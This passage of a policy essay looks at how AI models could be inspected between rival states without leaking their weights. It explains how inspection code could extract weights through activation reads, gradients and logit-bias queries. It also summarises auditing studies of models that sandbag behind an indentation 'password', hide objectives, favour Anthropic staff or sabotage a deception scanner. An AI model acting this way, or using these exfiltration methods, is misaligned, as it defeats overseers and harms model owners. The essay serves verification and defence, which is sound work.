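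The winner, Linus Åkesson, used 66 lines of code in three files. His documentation describes a standard method of smoothing both spectra, comparing the shapes of their peaks, and checking that the suspect warhead gives off enough total radiation. The flaw is that two of the files define the number type float_t differently. One defines it as eight bytes long, while the other uses a standard library's four-byte definition. The first file passes a list of eight-byte numbers to the second, which reads them as four-byte numbers.

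The misreading makes each measurement fill two places in the list, so the comparison covers only the first half of the spectrum. It also compresses the measurements, so 10 and 1,000 come out fairly close. A country could therefore remove most of the plutonium, leave a little to produce faint peaks in the first half, and add another material that radiates strongly in the second half. The total would look right, and the program would accept the fake. Craver noted that a reader who missed the confusion over float_t would find nothing else suspicious.

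The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, warned that a program of this kind could let states take credit for disarmament without disarming. It added that no standards existed for writing or reviewing arms control code. The contest showed that a programmer can hide a flaw in 66 readable lines written for this purpose, and a serious test of an AI model could easily be longer. The contest did not measure how often reviewers miss such flaws, and the judges knew that every entry had one.

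In an AI inspection the roles would be reversed, with the inspector writing the code and the owner reviewing it for hidden ways to extract more than the inspector had declared. A graph that recorded the type of every array would have exposed Åkesson's trick, because a checker could see that one step produced eight-byte numbers and the next expected four-byte ones. It would not have ruled out the "not a number" trick, which needs only ordinary arithmetic and a comparison.

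### AI reviewers

AI models have become good at finding flaws in code. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that in July 2026 an intern at the security firm STAR Labs, who had never worked on the Linux kernel, disclosed a years-old vulnerability found with AI assistance. Similar assistance could greatly reduce the work an owner must do to review a program carefully.

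Another case from 2026 shows why a clean report would not prove that a program has no bugs. A single change to the Linux kernel in 2023 introduced two serious bugs into about 2,500 lines of code. Anthropic's Mythos model found one but missed the other, closely related bug, which a human researcher later found, according to Security Affairs' *Bad Epoll Flaw Gives Attackers Root Access on Linux and Android*.

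Both cases concern accidental bugs. A hostile inspector would plant its flaw deliberately, and could presumably test many versions against the best available AI reviewers and submit one that got through. It might also put text in the code to mislead the reviewing model. Dasu and colleagues, who used a language model to translate eBPF programs, explicitly left this kind of attack out of their study. I suspect AI reviewers would catch most tricks at the level of the 2015 contest, but I know of no published contest that has tested them against flaws made to fool them. Even a very good reviewer can't guarantee that a program is safe, and a single missed flaw could be enough for the owner to lose the weights.

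### Proofs attached to code

The inspector could supply a proof that the program has some property, which would give the owner stronger assurance than a probability. This is compatible with Rice's theorem, which only rules out a tool that decides every case unaided. The owner only has to check that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones, which is much easier than finding the proof. If the inspector can't produce one, the owner refuses the program.

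Linux developers have been trying this with eBPF. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) proposed that the user supply a proof when the verifier cannot establish that a program is safe. In the example with the 800-byte space, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, and its essential step is that n + (800 − n) = 800. The software that searches for proofs has more than 500,000 lines, but the kernel needs to trust only a checker of about 5,000. With this addition, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 previously rejected programs. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked them in about three seconds.

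Cai and colleagues found 13 serious bugs in the small checker as well. For some kinds of step, it accepted the stated conclusion without checking anything. They showed that an attacker could forge proofs to get the kernel to accept unsafe programs. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof, written in Lean, that it accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows. Keel also ran 1.3 times as fast as the original. An owner using it would still have to trust several other things, including the part of the verifier that generates the statements to be proved and the compiler that turns Keel into machine code.

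In Heimdall, a system built by Dasu and colleagues, a language model translated 115 eBPF programs from C into Rust, which has stricter rules about memory. A separate tool then proved that, under stated conditions, 109 of the translations behaved like the originals. Nobody had to trust the model, because the tool would reject a wrong translation. An inspector might similarly write its test in ordinary Python and use AI to produce a restricted version along with a proof. This is speculation, and a test that uses a large model would be harder to reason about than a small kernel program.

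The harder problem is deciding what to prove. Fink, who is developing another proof system for eBPF, describes defining a shared safety policy as a central design problem, even though Linux developers have been working out the rules for years. For a model inspection, the two states could probably agree on formal statements that a test ends within an hour, opens no network connection and returns exactly one bit. But a test that copied that bit directly from one of the model's weights would also provably meet all three conditions.

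## What permitted results can reveal about the weights

A graph that copies out a whole layer can look as harmless to an owner as one that copies a single bit. Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs x by a grid of weights W to get a list of outputs y:

y = Wx

The toy layer's weights form a grid with one row, (2, −1), and the algebra that recovers them also works on a real layer.

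### Recovering a layer from its inputs and outputs

The down_proj step in Llama 3.1 8B, which the three-neuron test altered, turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096. Its W therefore has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 58.7 million weights. Each token in a prompt produces one list of inputs and one list of outputs. Suppose an inspector saves 14,336 such pairs, then lines up the inputs as the columns of a square matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Then Y = WX. If no input is a combination of the others, X has an inverse, and

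W = YX⁻¹

Seven prompts of 2,048 tokens contain 14,336 tokens. If every prompt opens with the same marker, that position produces the same input seven times, so the inspector needs a few extra tokens. At 16 bits per number, the saved inputs take up 411 MB and the outputs 117 MB, or 528 MB in total. This is an inefficient way to steal the matrix, which is itself only 117 MB, but it would work in theory.

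In practice, rounding makes the weights harder to recover. Given the inputs (3, 1) and (3.01, 1), the toy layer computes 5 and 5.02. If the server rounds both outputs to 5.0, solving for the weights gives 0 and 5 instead of 2 and −1. Because the inputs are so similar, a small error in the outputs causes a large error in the weights. Inputs from ordinary text will often be similar too, so 14,336 pairs is a minimum. A careful thief would save more pairs and look for the weights that fit them best.

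Choosing the inputs is easier. If a graph sets the first of the 14,336 inputs to 1 and the rest to 0, the output is the first column of W. Repeating this for every input is equivalent to replacing X with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the outputs form WI = W. Rounding introduces no error, because multiplying 16-bit weights by 1 or 0 is exact. The inspector already knows the inputs, so it only has to save the 117 MB of outputs. The graph gets the input of down_proj, overwrites it, gets the output and saves it. All four operations also appear in the three-neuron test, which has five steps. If the language lets a graph apply a layer to any array, the inspector can skip the prompts and apply down_proj directly to the identity matrix.

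This matrix holds less than 1% of the model's weights, but nearly all the rest are in linear layers that the inspector can read in the same way. NDIF's safeguards were not designed to stop this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that users interact with a copy of the parameters and cannot directly access the originals. That protects researchers from each other's changes, but someone could still steal the weights by reading the copy.

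Banning graphs that feed in the identity matrix would not stop an inspector from recovering a layer's weights, because any invertible square matrix R also works. The inspector knows R and can undo its effect afterwards, and R can look like ordinary test data. Banning graphs that save a layer's inputs and outputs would rule out a lot of ordinary research. One published NNsight example, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an answer, saves the activations and gradients of every part on a list. Gradients also reveal weights, because the gradient at a linear layer's input is the gradient at its output multiplied by the transpose of W. In principle, 4,096 independent pairs of input and output gradients, about 151 MB, would be enough to recover the weights of down_proj.

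The identity test looks suspicious only because it returns so much data, and the inspector can hide that by requesting one column at a time. Each column is 8 kilobytes, far less than the megabyte that the three-neuron test returned.

### What outsiders took from commercial models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) recovered the final-layer weights of two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They had no access to activations and used only answers that any customer could buy.

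The final layer turns a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, into a score for each token in the vocabulary. There are many more scores than h, so they can't vary freely. Suppose the width is one and the final weights are 1, 2 and 3. Every list of scores is then a multiple of (1, 2, 3), such as (2, 4, 6) or (5, 10, 15). Anyone who sees a few lists can tell that each was computed from a single number, and can work out the weights except for their overall scale. With a real model, the attacker collects more than h lists and counts how many are linearly independent. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's width.

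The same calculation gives the final layer's weights, apart from an unknown mixing of the columns, because the attacker never sees the layer's inputs. An inspector who can save activations sees those inputs. The attack still worked on four open models stored at 16-bit precision, where the typical error in a recovered weight was below 0.0001, compared with 0.02 for a random guess.

OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and so reconstructed the full list of scores. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo this way cost $200 for one version and $800 for another. OpenAI confirmed the width was right and asked them not to publish it.

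Withholding the probabilities would have helped less than one might expect. Even if a service returns only the likeliest token, an attacker can raise another token's bias until the service returns that one instead. The bias required reveals the difference between the two tokens' scores. The best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score and recovered each one to 18 bits of precision. This precision was possible despite the coarse outputs because the attacker had fine control over the inputs. Intervention graphs give an inspector similar control at every layer.

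OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the final layer, because the steps between layers aren't linear. That nonlinearity would not stop an inspector whose graphs can read and write between the layers, because the inspector could work on each linear layer separately.

A later paper, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), considers an attacker who controls the server and hides weights in ordinary-looking replies to customers. The proposed defence recomputes the replies on a trusted machine, using the same random seed, and flags words that the model was unlikely to have produced. On one open model with 30 billion parameters, this left the attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more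 than 200 days. But the defence explicitly excludes models that reveal their weights as intended behaviour, and the identity test belongs in that category. The owner's server computes the test result correctly, so a second run would match the first.

### A cap on everything that leaves

Instead of trying to recognise every theft in disguise, the owner can enforce an output budget. If a test has M possible results, its answer carries at most b = log₂M bits. N such tests carry at most

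B = N × b

bits. This holds even if the inspector chooses each test after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose that B bits of answers let the inspector identify some secret with probability p. Without any inspection, it could make up the answers by tossing a coin B times. It would hit on the right ones with probability 1/2ᴮ, and so would identify the secret with probability at least p/2ᴮ. An inspection therefore multiplies the inspector's chance of guessing right by at most 2ᴮ.

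Limiting how much data can leave a data centre is strong protection for a secret as large as a model's weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so copying it verbatim at 1,000 bytes per answer would take about 16 million answers.

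A thief doesn't need an exact copy, however. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker could shrink a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 before sending them out, then restore most of the performance with some retraining. The factor of 16 comes from experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The factor of 100 is less certain for a full-strength copy, because it relies partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals, not on how well the restored models work. The table shows how long each copy of a 16 GB model would take at a thousand tests a day.

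| Size of each answer | Verbatim | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 16 days | 1 day | 4 hours |
| 1,000 bytes | 44 years | 2.7 years | 160 days |
| 1 bit | 350,000 years | 22,000 years | 3,500 years |

For a one-terabyte model, all these durations are about 60 times as long. The thief would have to compress the weights on the owner's machine before sending them out. Arbitrary code could certainly do this, and a graph could do it at least crudely if the permitted operations include rounding and packing several small numbers into one.

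The table also shows why a limit on each test is not enough. With a megabyte per test, the inspector gets the whole down_proj matrix in 118 tests. The owner has to keep a running total of the data released, including in tests by any other state that might share its results with the inspector.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes an early version of this argument, applied to AI companies defending against hackers. It gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop all thefts short of a physical break-in, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. The main doubt was whether a company's replies to its customers would add up to much more data than the model itself. Inspections avoid this problem because only the inspector receives replies, and it needs far less text than a company's customers do.

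Thiergart (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turns the idea into a draft requirement, *Prevent Exfiltration*, for sites that should withstand the most capable states. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave where the weights are stored, so the limit holds even if nobody notices the attack. Thiergart assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and calls for other protections if it isn't. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest capping the flow of data between groups of chips to show that a state isn't using them together for a large training run. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring.

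These caps work for arbitrary code too, but a graph lets the owner compute the size of each result in advance. An owner with a fixed budget can then reject a test or ask for a shorter result without using any of that budget.

### Secrets small enough to fit

A few yes-or-no answers can reveal other design secrets besides the number of layers. Thirteen are enough to find the width of any model narrower than 8,192, and three can identify a training technique that the inspector has already narrowed down to eight candidates. A 1,000-byte answer can hold a paragraph or two about the architecture. Any budget large enough for a useful inspection can therefore leak some of these details. The owner has to protect them by controlling which questions the inspector can ask, which is difficult because, as the previous section showed, it is hard to tell from a graph what its answer will mean.

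Distillation is another way around the cap. A developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, with no need to see the weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

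At 1,000 bytes per answer, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 150 MB, about a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. An inspector running a thousand tests a day could collect that many answers in five months. Anthropic's figures measure the size of the campaigns, not the improvement in the models trained on them, so it is unclear how much any of the three developers gained. Still, an output budget under which copying the weights verbatim would take 44 years could allow a serious attempt to imitate the model.

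If the owner already sells access to the model, a rival can attempt this without any inspection, so the inspection matters mainly for what it reveals about the internals. If the owner keeps the model entirely to itself, every full-text answer gives the rival new information.

Yes-or-no answers make imitation much harder. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku, attempt problems and then put ten yes-or-no questions about each attempt to a stronger model, Claude Opus. On the easier sets, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only the stronger models had solved before. On the harder sets, it solved 7% to 38%. But Opus had access to the correct solutions while it answered, so these gains don't necessarily show that a few yes-or-no answers are enough to imitate a model.

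But Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku alone scored 67% on them. On a set of difficult exam questions called Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 7.9% with Opus's help and 6.5% without. On competition mathematics, it did better without Opus's help. So most of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work, and little came from the ten bits. Each new problem also needs another ten answers, so the method falls far short of transferring the stronger model's abilities. Replacing Haiku with Opus as the questioner did raise the score on Humanity's Last Exam to 13.1%, which suggests that better questions make each bit more useful.

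### Timing and error messages

The budget is accurate only if the owner counts everything the inspector can observe. For example, a graph might contain a training loop that stops after 1 to 1,024 rounds and then returns yes or no. The answer is one bit, but an inspector who can work out the number of rounds from the delay gets another ten bits. A hostile inspector could make the number of rounds depend directly on a weight.

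Errors can also reveal information about the weights. A graph can divide by a number that is zero only if a certain weight is negative, or select an entry that exists only if a layer is wider than 5,000. The inspector then learns about the weight or the layer's width from whether the test fails. Some error messages reveal more. When an experimenter tries to multiply two arrays with incompatible dimensions, PyTorch reports the dimensions of both, which could reveal a width the owner meant to hide.

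Most published attacks and defences set these channels aside. Carlini and colleagues assumed that their attacker learned nothing from timing, though they cite earlier work in which an attacker who shared a server with a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. Redwood Research says an upload limit has to account for signals such as message timing. It expects a developer could keep them negligible, but this is an untested judgement by an author who disclaims expertise in security.

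For an inspection, the remedy is fairly simple because nobody needs the answer quickly. The owner can release all results at a fixed time, such as noon the next day, in messages of a fixed length, and replace every error message with "no result". A test that returns yes, no or "no result" has three possible outcomes, so it counts as log₂3, or about 1.6 bits. If the owner refuses some tests after reading them, refusals should count too, since they show the inspector what the owner considers sensitive.

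Graphs make this easier than arbitrary code does. When every array has a fixed size and every loop a fixed number of rounds, the running time hardly depends on the numbers in the arrays, and the owner can estimate it beforehand and allow enough time for every test to finish. With arbitrary code, the owner would have to stop any program that overran and return "no result", so the inspector might lose some legitimate tests.

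### Ways to shrink an answer

The largest savings come from deciding what the inspector actually needs. Suppose that it gives the model 1,000 questions about cyberattacks, after altering the activations that it suspects of hiding the ability. The owner could release any of the following:

| Released result | Possible results | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong for each question | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
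| Number of right answers | 1,001 | 10 |
| Percentage right, to the nearest whole number | 101 | 6.7 |
| Whether the score passes an agreed threshold | 2 | 1 |

The last option works like the information barrier in a warhead inspection. An inspector who can choose both the quantity and the threshold can still find any 16-bit weight with 16 answers, but copying the whole down_proj matrix that way would take about 940 million answers, or more than 2,500 years at a thousand a day.

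Rounding without a budget gives much weaker protection. Suppose an activation is 5.3 and the server returns 5. If the inspector adds 0.1, the server still returns 5, but if it adds 0.2, the server returns 6 (taking halves upward). The activation is therefore at least 5.3 and less than 5.4, and smaller steps would narrow it further. A graph could also multiply the activation by 1,000 before the server rounds it. Rounding reduces the number of bits per answer, so the inspector needs more tests, but with enough of them it can still recover the hidden digits.

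Governments have recently tried several of these methods together on medical records. *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a pilot between the NHS in England and the US National Cancer Institute, in which researchers studied childhood cancers so rare that neither country has many cases. The researchers chose from preset types of query, such as counts, means and survival statistics, through an interface that required no code. The system ran each approved query behind both countries' firewalls and took only totals and averages from each site. An enclave combined these so that neither side saw the other's figures. The system then added random noise and hid any result below 5.

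The noise satisfies differential privacy, which requires that no published result be more than e^ε times as likely with one set of records as with another that differs by one patient. The pilot used ε = 1, so the limit was about 2.7. Adding or removing a patient changes a count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with an average size of 1 satisfies the rule. A true count of 100 would usually be published as a number between 98 and 102.

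Hiding small results is not enough without the noise. Someone could ask for the number of patients in a region, then for the number under 15, and subtract. If the answers are 100 and 99, the difference describes the one patient who is 15 or older, although both counts are far above 5. With noise on both answers, the difference reveals very little about that patient. But the guarantee weakens with each answer, because the factors multiply. After ten answers about the same patient, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so noisy answers need a budget too.

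This pilot is encouraging in some ways for model inspection. The English registry completed the approval process in about two months, while similar international projects usually take more than a year. The Government Digital Service attributes part of this speed to publishing the value of ε and the rules for hiding results, which let officials discuss the risk in concrete terms. But the two countries are close allies, and neither was trying to deceive the other. When the account appeared in October 2025, the pilot had not yet produced any statistics from real patients.

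Some of the pilot's methods also fail to protect a model's weights. Averaging hides individual patients' data, but it doesn't hide a linear layer's weight matrix W, because the layer's average output is W multiplied by its average input. Even if the owner requires every result to be an average over 1,000 prompts, the inspector can recover W from 14,336 averages. Withholding results that draw on too few prompts fails for the same reason.

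Noise is also harder to apply. Differential privacy compares two sets of records that differ by one person, and a model has no obvious equivalent. An owner could compare two models that differ in one weight and add enough noise to hide that difference. But that noise would not hide the model's width or number of layers, which involve all the weights at once. Alternatively, the owner could flip each yes-or-no answer with a probability of one in four. Each answer would then carry at most 0.19 bits, so five noisy answers would give the inspector no more information than one accurate answer. The owner might as well allow a fifth as many tests and answer them accurately, unless a single answer is so sensitive that the inspector should not be certain of it.

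The pilot's preset list of queries carries over best. If the two states agree on the tests and thresholds before the inspection starts, the inspector can't use one answer to choose the next question, so it can't home in on a weight or a width. Agreed tests with one-bit answers at fixed times would probably protect the weights better than any rule about which graphs look suspicious. But the inspector would have to know in advance what to look for and what score counts as a violation, and it couldn't follow up on an odd result.

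## Which tests a restricted language rules out

A list of tests agreed in advance can find only what its drafters thought to look for, which is the inspector's main reason for wanting to run arbitrary code. Taylor and colleagues describe a hiding model in the auditing game, Oak, that did badly only at hacking exercises in which it used software tools. Its "password" was the indentation of the tool descriptions. Oak imitated a weaker model when they were indented by the usual four spaces and performed at full strength when they were indented by two. An inspector writing a list of tests a year ahead would probably not have thought to include a change of indentation.

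An inspector also needs to follow up on what it finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. They then set an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps on its own, to find out what was odd about the model. The agent rarely succeeded by chatting with it. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A prepared list of tests might have included having the model write the user's side, but comparing companies made sense only after the model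 had invented those users.

In some searches, each test depends on the result of the previous one. With arbitrary code, the inspector could put such a search into one program, run it on the owner's site and receive only the conclusion. A restricted language would probably require the inspector to run the search from its own side, reading each result before writing and sending the next test. The owner would then review every step, and every result would count against the output budget. A search of 200 steps that returned 1,000 bytes each time would use 200 kilobytes, even though the conclusion might fit in one bit.

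### How the test methods divide

A test is hard to fit into a graph when nobody knows beforehand which steps it will take, or how many. The available arithmetic operations are rarely the obstacle, since matrix multiplication, addition and a few simple functions are enough to build most neural networks.

A graph can express a loop that runs three times as three copies of the loop's contents, one after another. In principle, any program with a time limit can become a finite graph this way, but the graph might have billions of steps. The owner's software could still calculate how much compute the graph would use and the size of its result, but nobody could read it to see what it was for. So most of the tests that a restricted language rules out are possible in principle but too large or too awkward to write.

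| Test | What it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a middle layer's prediction | One layer's activations and the model's own final layer | Fixed graph |
| Swapping activations between runs | Two inputs and a copying step | Fixed graph |
| Applying a trained probe | One weighted sum and a threshold | Fixed graph |
| Changing activations throughout a long answer | A loop over generated tokens | Larger language |
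| Intervening only if an activation is high | A condition on an intermediate value | Larger language |
| Translating activations into labelled features or words | A second network | Larger language |
| Adaptive search | A choice of next step that depends on the last result | General code |
| Long agent tasks with working tools | A computer on which the model can run commands | General code |
| A method invented during the inspection | Unknown in advance | Usually general code |

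Researchers call the first of these methods the logit lens. It applies the model's final layer to activations from halfway through the model. The package page for NDIF's *nnsight* shows that this takes only three steps: get a layer's output, apply the model's final rescaling step and output layer, and pick the token with the highest score. When a model gives a wrong answer, an inspector could use the logit lens to check whether the right answer scored highest at an earlier layer. A probe is even simpler. It multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold.

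A test that alters activations throughout an answer of more than one token needs a loop. The model runs once per token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next run, so the test has to repeat the alteration on every run. The model's output determines when the answer ends. The language therefore needs a "repeat" operation with a cap on the number of tokens.

Simple conditions need no branching, because arithmetic can do the same job. Let c be 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it does not. Then

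new value = c × a + (1 − c) × b

gives a in the first case and b in the second. To replace activations above 10 with 0, set a to 0 and b to the original activation. An activation of 12 becomes 0, and an activation of 8 stays 8. The graph has to compute both options every time, though. That costs nothing when the options are two numbers, but a search in which each of 20 yes-or-no results leads to a different follow-up has more than a million possible paths. If the follow-ups are all the same test with a different number plugged in, the graph can select the number and avoid the problem. It cannot do this when each result calls for a different sort of test.

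A more practical problem is that some tests use an auxiliary network, which runs on ordinary arithmetic but which somebody has to supply. One example is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, many of which people can label, such as "criticism of government". Another is an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions in words about another model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that the company Goodfire had published for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. An outsider could not make one for a secret model, because training it takes a great many of that model's activations. The inspector would have to train the network on the owner's site or trust one that the owner had made.

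Sending the activations to the inspector instead would mean transferring much more data. Sheshadri and colleagues took activations from 50 prompts at one layer. If each prompt had 100 tokens, the activations, at 8,192 numbers per token, would come to 82 MB, while the features or the oracle's answers would take up perhaps a page of text.

Long agent tasks also depend on general code, because the model under test has to run commands of its own. For the hacking exercises on which Oak hid its ability, Taylor and colleagues gave the model command-line and Python tools inside an isolated environment, where it had to find a hidden piece of text. An owner would have to provide such an environment, and arbitrary code would then run on the machine even if the inspector had written none.

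An inspector can run some agent tasks without a real computer. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work. In one test, an AI auditor played an employee and asked the model to repair a crashing program that scanned AI outputs for deception. The auditor made up the results of the model's commands, and the model changed the program so that it no longer looked for deception. An inspector could run this kind of simulation from its own machines with only a command for generating text, though every reply would count against the output budget. A simulation also can't show whether a model's attack on a real computer would succeed.

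An owner could offer a menu of a few ready-made computer environments. These would cover familiar tasks, including Oak's hacking exercises. But the inspector could not build a new environment to test a new suspicion, and an owner who knew the menu could train its model to behave well in every environment on it.

Methods invented during an inspection are harder to classify. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried several methods that the auditors had not used. One, which showed some promise, added random noise to activations to see whether a hidden ability appeared. A graph language with a random-number operation could have expressed this method the same day, since it only combined familiar steps in a new way. Other methods need more revision. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their sparse autoencoders and oracles too long and noisy for an agent to use, so they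 went through several rounds of filtering. One filter used a language model to judge whether the features at each token shared a theme. A researcher can make this sort of revision in an afternoon, but it would take longer if a rival government had to approve each version.

### NNsight's move to ordinary Python

NNsight's history is some evidence that researchers value ordinary code. The 2025 system from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues sent graphs to the server, but later versions run the researcher's Python directly. According to NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2, the package captures the code inside the marked block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code needs a layer's output, it waits until the model has computed it, then receives the actual numbers rather than a placeholder. Version 0.8.4, which NDIF published in November 2026, works in much the same way,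 and NDIF invites users to "write ordinary Python". The same block can run on a laptop or on NDIF's servers.

The change matters most for loops and conditions. While NNsight was recording a graph, an activation had no value yet, so the researcher needed a special graph operation instead of an ordinary "if" statement to test whether it was above 10. Code that runs alongside the model can use Python's own "if" and "for". One example for version 0.6.2 generates five tokens and sets a layer's output to zero only at the third.

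Neither package page gives a reason for the switch. Researchers may have kept wanting experiments that the graph could not express, though Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues maintained that it could already express anything a researcher could write in PyTorch. If they were right, the gain was convenience. The forum post *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, in which one of the developers describes the graph-building version, also suggests that convenience mattered to the team. They chose an interface based on ordinary PyTorch code because it was easier to use and made complex customisations more readable.

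On either explanation, developers who already had a working restricted language moved away from it, which suggests that writing real experiments in one was a burden. The move is much weaker evidence about what an inspection needs. NNsight's users are researchers who mostly study models with public weights, so switching to Python put few secrets at risk. The owner of a secret model would risk far more by allowing Python. Convenience should also matter less to an inspector, because it can have specialists or AI systems rewrite a Python test as a graph. NDIF already publishes instructions that help coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex write NNsight experiments.

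Some limits also remained after the move because they come from the model, not the notation. Version 0.6.2 still reports an error if a program tries to access an early layer after the model has gone past it, as NDIF warns. Much the same rule kept cycles out of the graph.

### What auditors found with different access

If a restricted language greatly hampers the inspector, auditors who use one should find less. The auditing experiments described here don't test this, because they vary the level of access or the tools, and none gives two groups the same access to the same model while one writes graphs and the other writes Python. The experiments can still show which abilities an interface most needs to provide.

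In the best-known auditing game, Anthropic challenged human teams in 2025 to find a hidden objective in a model trained to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a second attempt in which AI agents replaced the people. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the objective in 13% of runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic developed it on the same model that it used for the test. The data search would also be hard for an inspector to obtain, because the owner would have to make the training data available whether the inspector used Python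 or a graph.

Taylor and colleagues compared two levels of access more directly in the game that included Oak. After the first round, the auditors got another 80 person-hours on the same five models and could now retrain them. The table gives the auditors' stated probability that each model was hiding something.

| Model | Truth | First round | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hiding | 25% | 96% |
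| Oak | Hiding | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Retraining exposed Cedar and helped to clear Maple, but the auditors lost confidence that Oak was hiding anything, so their score rose only from one correct verdict to two. They ran out of time to retrain any model on the hacking exercises, and Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would probably have caught Oak. The score therefore seems to understate how useful retraining is. But the auditors had more time as well as more access, and had already studied these models for 160 hours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, let alone that of notation.

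AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to train the model to show each behaviour and two to train it not to confess. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

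| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with a helper writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Agent supplies the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

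The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts at once. Without it, the agent often ignored a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the agent never used it.

Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. The attempt to make models more honest did harm because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. Such false confessions could be worse than no result in an inspection between rivals.

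These findings weaken the inspector's case for running arbitrary code on the owner's machines. The three best tools only need the model under test to continue a piece of text, and the helper could run on the inspector's computers. A menu with one flexible command for generating text could support all three tools if the owner accepted text without the usual markers for user and assistant. The agent also worked from a short list of named tools, much as an inspector with a menu would.

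There are two reasons for caution, though. The tools' developers had 12 practice models whose secrets they knew, and they could rewrite a tool whenever it worked badly. An inspector facing a rival's model could practise only on other models. The agent was also weak by late-2026 standards. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how they set up a tool for the agent mattered as much as the underlying technique, and they suggest this may change as agents improve. A stronger agent might also write its own tools if the interface let it. Since the 56 models are public, researchers could test this fairly easily by giving the same agent equal access to activations and letting it write Python in half of the runs and approved graphs in the other half.

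Short answers may also hide sabotage, as the sabotage experiment shows. Treutlein and colleagues mixed their three saboteurs with two benign models and ran Anthropic's usual automated audit, which produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor then classified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit. The automated audit by itself exposed only one saboteur. The other two had average scores much like those of the benign models, because a few damning transcripts barely changed the average across thousands of ordinary ones. The auditor found these two saboteurs by reading the worst-scoring transcripts.

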